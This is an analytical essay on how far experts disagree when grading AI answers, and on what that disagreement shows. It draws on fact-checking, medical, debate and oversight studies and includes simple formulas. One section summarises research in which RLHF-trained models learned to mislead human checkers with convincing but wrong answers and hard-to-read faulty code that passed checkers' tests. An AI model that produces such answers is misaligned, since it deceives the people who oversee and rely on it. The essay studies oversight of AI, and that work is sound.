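|---|---|
| Type of source, such as scholarly or journalistic | 0.83 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 |
| Whether the evidence supports a claim | 0.39 |

The experts agreed far more about political neutrality than about whether claims were supported. For neutrality, they followed a flowchart with named rules and examples. For claims, they had one general rule. They were to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and otherwise accept it, even if it was ambiguous. Each expert had to decide what counted as a clear contradiction.

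Wilde and colleagues recorded the experts' reasons and found that most of the disagreement came from how strictly the experts applied this rule, not from different views of the facts. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two fact-checkers can read the same speeches and still disagree about whether the speeches show that most states say this.

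An alpha of 0.39 may be less bad than it sounds, because alpha, like kappa, tends to be low when most answers should be accepted. About 20% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. If each expert rejected about 20% of the claims, an alpha of 0.39 would mean that two experts differed on roughly 20% of them, which is close to the rate at which physicians disagree on HealthBench.

When two fact-checkers disagreed, a more senior expert decided which label counted as correct. This makes the labels more consistent, but Elangovan and colleagues argue that an adjudicator's verdict is only one more expert opinion, since another adjudicator might have chosen a different label.

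Some disagreements did involve plain mistakes. Wilde and colleagues built an AI judge to check claims, and senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, one answer included the false claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force. Because the review covered only claims the judge had rejected, it couldn't find false claims that the judge and the experts had both accepted.

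The judge's other rejections in that group were probably errors, and such errors strongly affect the published results. In May 2026, Wilde and colleagues used the judge to grade four AI models, and an answer passed only if it contained no false claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 91% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59%, even though the judge rejected only 0.85% of GPT-5.5's claims and 4.3% of Claude's. Claude's answers averaged 17 claims. A judge that wrongly rejected 1% of correct claims would fail about 16% of fully correct answers of that length.

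### Researchers grading research

In research, experts often have to judge whether work is worth using, which is harder to define than whether a claim is true. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, is best known for extending the time-horizon trend, but it also covered such tasks. In one, according to Newsroom America, AI models designed new tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful.

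Even so, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can clear that bar without being good enough for METR's staff to want it.

METR's researchers are well placed to judge these designs because they run such tests themselves. But as colleagues, they probably share many ideas about what makes a good test. Researchers elsewhere might judge the designs more or less strictly, even if those at METR largely agree with each other.

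In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No experiment can establish how good a philosophical argument is, so the scoring standard must ultimately come from human judgment. If philosophers disagree about the arguments, the limit that Elangovan and colleagues describe should apply to both human and AI scorers.

Experts can also judge how valuable AI's work is as a whole. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These agents still fail often, but an expert may be willing to discard half of an agent's work if the rest saves enough time. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether experts agree on individual answers.

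OpenAI's researchers also differ widely in how much they use the agents. In October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, while the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. Some of that difference must come from their jobs, since agents are much better at some kinds of work than others.

### Facts, standards and mistakes

Experts can disagree about an answer because they lack information, because they apply different standards, or because one of them has made a mistake.

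| Source of disagreement | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | A patient doesn't mention her other medicines, and two physicians make different assumptions | Asking the patient |
| Standards | Two fact-checkers know the same speeches but differ on how many states make "most" | Agreeing on a rule |
| Expert error | A fact-checker overlooks a restriction that is still in force | Pointing out the mistake |

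To find out which of these is the cause, one could give both experts the same information and ask them to judge again. If they still differed, each could read the other's reasons. An expert who had overlooked something would usually admit it, while two experts with different standards would both stand by their verdicts. The test is imperfect because some people defer to a confident colleague without being persuaded.

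Nobody has sorted HealthBench's disagreements this way, but the 31% calculated earlier gives a rough idea of how many are connected with missing information. The rest are a mixture of standards and errors. To separate those two, researchers would have to show physicians the same case twice. If the case has a correct verdict, a physician who reverses an earlier verdict without new information must have been wrong once. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't run this test with HealthBench, but they cite pathology research in which doctors who saw the same biopsy again repeated their diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. Based on this result, they suggest that individual physicians' inconsistency could account for 20 to 40% of the variation they couldn't explain.

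More capable AI could reduce disagreements about facts when those facts are available. It can search public records faster than a fact-checker, and it can ask a patient about her other medicines before it gives advice. Physicians may still disagree about how much it should ask, which is a dispute about standards rather than facts. Among HealthBench's groups of criteria, physicians disagreed most often about whether a response had sought enough context, in 30% of cases.

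AI could probably help most with expert error. In Huang and colleagues' *DeepFact*, specialists became much more accurate after weighing an AI system's reasons against their own, though they never caught a mistake that the AI system had also made.

Greater capability does much less to resolve disagreements about standards. An AI system can avoid some of them by writing more precisely, for example by naming the governments that have criticized the Security Council instead of claiming that most states have. But it can't discover how much evidence "most states" requires, because that depends on what readers want the phrase to mean.

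People can settle such questions by writing better rules. When Wilde and colleagues refined their guidelines for classifying sources, agreement (alpha) rose from 0.74 to 0.82. The experts' work on the guidelines produced that improvement, and a weaker AI system would have benefited from it too.

This kind of agreement holds only among people who accept the rules. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree about their definition of neutrality. An alpha of 0.72 means experts can apply the definition consistently, but someone who thinks the definition itself favours one side would have no reason to accept their verdicts.

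### Whether experts disagree more about newer models

The most direct way to find out whether better AI makes experts disagree more or less is to repeat the same grading with each generation of models and compare the disagreement rates. No one seems to have published such a comparison for questions that only judgment can settle.

METR's ratings of test designs come closest to showing whether graders' disagreement rate changes as models improve, since they compare newer models with those of a year earlier. But they measure the quality of the designs, which can improve whether graders disagree more often, less often or just as often. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

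NewsBench doesn't provide such a series, although Forum AI replaces about 500 of its prompts every month. Forum AI uses AI judges to grade the answers at scale, and it trained them on labels that experts had already settled. An AI judge gives one verdict per claim, so the monthly scores wouldn't show whether fact-checkers had begun to disagree more often about newer models' claims.

A useful series would have several experts grade each answer separately, under the same guidelines every year. It would also mix answers from old and new models without revealing which were which. Otherwise, a change in the disagreement rate might come from changes in the experts rather than the answers. For example, physicians who have used AI for two years may expect more from it than they did at first. Having them regrade some old answers would show whether their standards had changed.

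## When better AI makes experts disagree more, and when less

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how expert disagreement could change from one generation of AI to the next. Disagreement can rise or fall as AI improves, and a fall can mean either that experts are catching the remaining errors or that they no longer notice them.

### Three numbers that set the disagreement rate

Suppose a share *q* of an AI system's answers is correct, and experts judge the answers independently. All experts have the same probability *s* of accepting a correct answer and *f* of accepting a wrong one.

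Two experts differ on a correct answer if one accepts it and the other rejects it, which has a probability of 2*s*(1 − *s*). The same reasoning gives 2*f*(1 − *f*) for a wrong answer. Weighting each by how common such answers are gives

disagreement rate = 2*qs*(1 − *s*) + 2(1 − *q*)*f*(1 − *f*)

Suppose experts accept 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. They disagree on 18% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. If the share of correct answers rises from 30% to 90%, the overall disagreement rate falls from 40% to 21%. The rate falls because the AI gives fewer wrong answers, which experts disagree on more often, even though the experts are no better at judging than before.

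Better answers can also increase disagreement. If experts accept only 10% of wrong answers (*f*) but only 70% of correct ones (*s*), perhaps because the correct ones are unfamiliar, the same improvement in the AI raises the disagreement rate from 25% to 40%. A higher share of correct answers reduces disagreement only when *s* is further from one half than *f* is.

So far *s* and *f* have stayed fixed. In practice, people give better AI harder questions, and the answers become harder to check.

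| | *q* | *s* | *f* | Disagreement rate | Verdicts that are mistaken | Wrong answers that both experts accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, answers easy to check | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| Better AI, answers hard to check | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 45% | 38% | 25% |
| Excellent AI, experts defer to it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10% | 9% | 81% |

As AI improves, disagreement first rises because experts struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. It then falls because they accept nearly everything. Experts make slightly fewer mistakes with the excellent AI than with the weak one, but only because the excellent AI is rarely wrong. When it is wrong, there is an 81% chance that both experts will accept its answer.

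If the experts caught 90% of the excellent AI's errors instead of accepting 90% of them, their disagreement rate would still be 10%, because *f*(1 − *f*) is the same for *f* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.9. We therefore can't tell from a low disagreement rate whether experts catch most errors or hardly any.

### How often people accept wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that training can make wrong answers more convincing without making correct answers much more common. They trained small AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve. People then checked output from before and after this training, with three minutes for an answer about a long text and ten for a computer program.

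| Task | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Implied disagreement on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 48%, then 45% |
| Questions about a text, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 50%, then 42% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 42%, then 50% |

The last column shows the disagreement the formula would imply if every checker had the same, average chance of accepting any wrong answer. People became worse at spotting errors in all three experiments, but the implied disagreement fell in two and rose in one.

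After training, the models selected or invented evidence more convincingly. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests checkers wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less, so the original reward was probably the cause, not greater capability. The checkers were in a hurry, and most weren't specialists.

Specialists with more time can still accept many wrong answers. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question and could search the web. On 222 questions, one clinician accepted 92% of GPT-4's correct answers and 56% of its wrong ones, close to the invented values of 0.9 and 0.5 used above. GPT-4 was right on 28% of these questions, so two such clinicians would disagree on about 40% of its answers. *FindTheFlaws* used questions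 chosen because GPT-4 tended to get them wrong, and clinicians may accept a smaller share of wrong answers on ordinary questions.

In the same project, programmers accepted only about 2% of faulty programs. They had to support a rejection with a test that the program failed, and a clinician has no equivalent way to test a diagnosis.

An AI system's reputation may also affect how often experts accept its mistakes. Partway through the medical study, the researchers told clinicians that the AI got only about 20% of these questions right. Agreement with the AI then fell from 69% to 58% for one clinician and hardly changed for the others. A good reputation could raise agreement, especially if experts can't easily check the answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI output that is harder to verify, and that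 explanations don't reliably prevent this.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, another medical review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

If two inexperienced radiologists read the same mammogram separately, exactly one of them would be right about 32% of the time, whether the AI's suggestion was correct or wrong. For two very experienced radiologists, the figure would rise from 29% when the suggestion was correct to 50% when it was wrong. Disagreement would therefore increase more among the very experienced radiologists, who resisted bad advice best. The experiment used simulated suggestions, 12 of which were wrong in the last 40 cases, so it can't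 measure how often radiologists follow errors from a real product.

False acceptance can rise even if experts judge answers the same way as before. Suppose an AI system gives 40 wrong answers, 20 obvious and 20 subtle, and experts accept 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones. They accept 20 of the 40, so *f* is 50%. If a better system makes only the 20 subtle errors, experts accept 18 of them and *f* rises to 90%. Patients or readers are slightly better off because experts accept two fewer errors, but an expert's approval is much weaker evidence that a doubtful answer is right.

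In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an AI system checked and accepted a large set of claims about heart treatment. Experts then reviewed 100 of them without seeing the system's verdicts and found five errors. Most were subtle, and none was an outright invention. For example, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats a minute instead of the guideline's 170.

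### Whether AI debate helps people judge

Debate is one proposed way to help people catch such errors. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge decides which answer is right. Proponents hope that pointing out a flaw is easier than defending a false claim, so that even a judge who knows less than the debaters can pick the right answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using non-experts and little-known topics in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Initial accuracy was below chance partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. When a single AI adviser argued for one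 answer instead, accuracy didn't improve (51% before and 49% after).

Debate made these judges more accurate, but if each had the average chance of being right, two of them would have disagreed on 48% of questions before the debate and 49% after it.

It is unclear whether people learned anything they could use on other questions. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but this increase was far from statistically significant. Debate also didn't reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

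A single persuasive AI adviser can make people's judgments less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those whose views matched the scientific consensus, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when an AI adviser argued against their initial belief. Debate gave better results than a single adviser, presumably because people also heard the other side.

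In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried cooperation instead. They selected 620 difficult exam questions where two AI advisers disagreed and one adviser's answer matched the answer key. The advisers looked for the exact point where they differed and could change their minds. A weaker AI judge then read the discussion and chose an answer.

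| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No advice | 19.6% |
| A debate between advisers who couldn't change sides | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both | 57.0% |
| A cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

Cooperation clearly beat debate, but always choosing the stronger adviser's first answer would have scored 64.6%. The judge didn't know which adviser was stronger, though a user who had seen the advisers' past results might.

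The advisers disagreed on every question before their discussion and on only about 2% after it. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. On more than a third of the questions, the advisers ended up sharing an answer that didn't match the answer key. The key may be wrong in some of these cases, since some of the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, but most were probably the advisers' mistakes. The discussion had removed the disagreement that would have prompted a person to look more closely.

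### When changing one's mind improves accuracy

Whether discussion helps depends on which verdicts people change. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give an exact rule for yes-or-no questions:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

Here *a* is the share of verdicts that are right at first, *b* is the share of wrong verdicts that change, and *h* is the share of right verdicts that change. Accuracy improves only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). To improve, an expert who starts with 90% accuracy must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one. Changing 30% of wrong verdicts and 5% of right ones would lower accuracy from 90% to 88.5%.

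Tang and Lin tested five AI models, not people. When told, without reasons, that a specialist assistant disagreed with their answer, all five became less accurate, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

The human specialists in *DeepFact*, who read an AI system's reasons before they reconsidered, did much better. After the first round they changed about 57% of their wrong verdicts and 4% of their right ones, a ratio of about 13. Because they started with 61% accuracy, they needed a ratio of only 1.6 to improve. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the reasons made the difference. But the rule does suggest that AI advice helps most where experts are often wrong, because more accurate experts have to be more selective about accepting it.

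### Errors that AI models share

A second AI opinion is worth less if both systems make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 AI models on a large multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company.

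This makes AI judges too lenient, because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, whose correct answers they sometimes rejected.

Asking many AI models doesn't settle which answer is correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user couldn't have known which one to believe. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer keys.

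*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

A short calculation shows why this matters. If two judges are each wrong on a share *e* of questions and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

share on which both are wrong = *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

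Suppose two judges are each wrong 10% of the time. Both are wrong on 1% of questions if their errors are independent, 2.8% if the correlation is 0.2, and 7.9% if it is 0.77. At 0.77, a second opinion exposes only about a fifth of the first judge's errors. The correlations in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* describe numerical forecasts, so applying them to right-or-wrong answers gives only a rough idea.

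Disagreement between AI judges can still help experts find errors. In the cardiology study, a second AI judge disputed some of the claims that the first system accepted. Experts found that 27.3% of the disputed claims they reviewed were wrong, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen claims. These rates are based on only five errors, but the gap is large enough to suggest that experts with little time should check the disputed claims first.

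### What disagreement proves without an answer key

Two experts who disagree can't both be entirely right, but even perfect agreement doesn't show how accurate they are. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, uses this asymmetry to test experts without an answer key.

Just counting how many answers each expert accepts can reveal mistakes. Suppose one expert accepts 8 of 10 answers and another accepts only 3 of the same 10. They must disagree on at least 5 answers, and one of them is wrong about each, so they made at least 5 mistakes between them, however many answers are actually correct.

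Suppose a hospital requires its reviewers to be right at least 80% of the time. Two reviewers who met this standard would make at most 4 mistakes between them on 10 answers, so at least one of these two has failed. The hospital can know this without understanding any medicine. Corrada-Emmanuel calls such a test a "no-knowledge alarm".

If we can compare the experts' verdicts answer by answer, their disagreement rate is enough to trigger the alarm. Their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate, so with a standard of 90% accuracy, the alarm goes off whenever they disagree on more than 20% of answers.

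The alarm doesn't show which expert is at fault, and two experts who apply different standards could trigger it without either making a mistake.

Its most serious limitation is that shared errors don't trigger it. The experts who defer to the excellent AI in the table above disagree on only 10% of answers and are right about 91% of the time, so they pass a 90% standard even though they accept nine out of ten wrong answers. Their verdicts alone couldn't rule out that the AI was right nearly every time.

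### Influence, stakes and AI checkers

The small model assumes that experts judge independently. In practice they talk to each other, read the same commentary and increasingly consult the same AI systems. If their verdicts on answers of each kind have correlation *ρ*, the disagreement rate becomes

independent disagreement rate × (1 − *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.6, the 45% disagreement rate in the middle row of the table falls to 18%, the same as in the first row. Each expert would still be wrong 38% of the time. Differences between questions also lower the disagreement rate, even if experts never communicate. If half of the wrong answers fool everyone and the other half fool nobody, *f* is 50% on average but experts never disagree about a wrong answer.

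The model also leaves out what experts stand to gain or lose. A physician who could be sued for following bad advice has a reason to reject doubtful answers, while a company that sells the AI has a reason to accept them. Suppose fear of blame lowers *s* from 0.9 to 0.7 and *f* from 0.5 to 0.2. For an AI system that is right 90% of the time, disagreement would rise from 21% to 41% even though the answers hadn't changed. Experts with opposite interests could disagree even more.

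AI may also check answers before experts see them, especially when it produces more than people can review. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that searches proposed solutions for errors and then tests whether each supposed error is real. The system cut the number of invalid solutions people had to review by an average of 46% compared with letting AI models vote.

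Such filters change all three numbers in the formula. They raise *q* by removing wrong answers, but they may also raise *f* if the errors they miss are subtle. An AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found only 60% of the mistakes that researchers had planted in published papers.

False alarms could lower *s* if they persuade experts to reject correct work. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), leading AI systems reviewed papers without planted errors. A panel judged 30% of their mathematical objections to astrophysics papers clearly false, and 67% of their mathematical objections to machine-learning papers. Only 3% of their general criticisms were clearly false. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI system assessed 908 review comments. It rejected 41 that two experts had both considered correct and accepted 13 that both had considered incorrect. It also sometimes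 predicted confidently that experts would agree when they didn't, so it can't yet replace measuring their disagreement directly.

### Data that would show which path experts are on

Studies that report disagreement rates also need to measure how often experts accept wrong answers. The simplest way to do this is to plant known errors among the answers the experts review.

| What is happening | Disagreement rate | Acceptance of planted errors |
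|---|---|---|
| AI improves and experts still catch its errors | Falls | Stays low |
| Answers become too hard for experts to check | Rises | Rises towards 50% |
| Experts defer to the AI | Falls | Rises towards 100% |

Researchers could measure *f* to within about ten percentage points by planting 100 errors and having one expert judge each, which is precise enough to distinguish 10%, 50% and 90%. If they repeat the same grading with each generation of AI, they could plant errors every time. They should also include answers known to be correct, because an expert who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

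*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a small test of this kind. Twelve experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI system's scores. The researchers had replaced 26 of those scores with clearly wrong ones. The experts knew that the AI could make mistakes but not that the researchers had planted some. Given a randomly chosen planted score and a randomly chosen sound one, the experts' ratings would identify the planted score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

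Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones AI makes naturally, so researchers should also recheck some of the answers that experts accepted, using much more time or a stronger method, such as an experiment or a formal proof like the Lean proof for Navier-Stokes. Suppose again that 95% of an AI system's answers are correct and that experts accept 95% of those. The disagreement rate would be 10% whether experts accept 90% of the wrong answers or only 10%, but a thorough recheck of 1,000 accepted answers would find about 47 errors in the first case and about 6 in the second.
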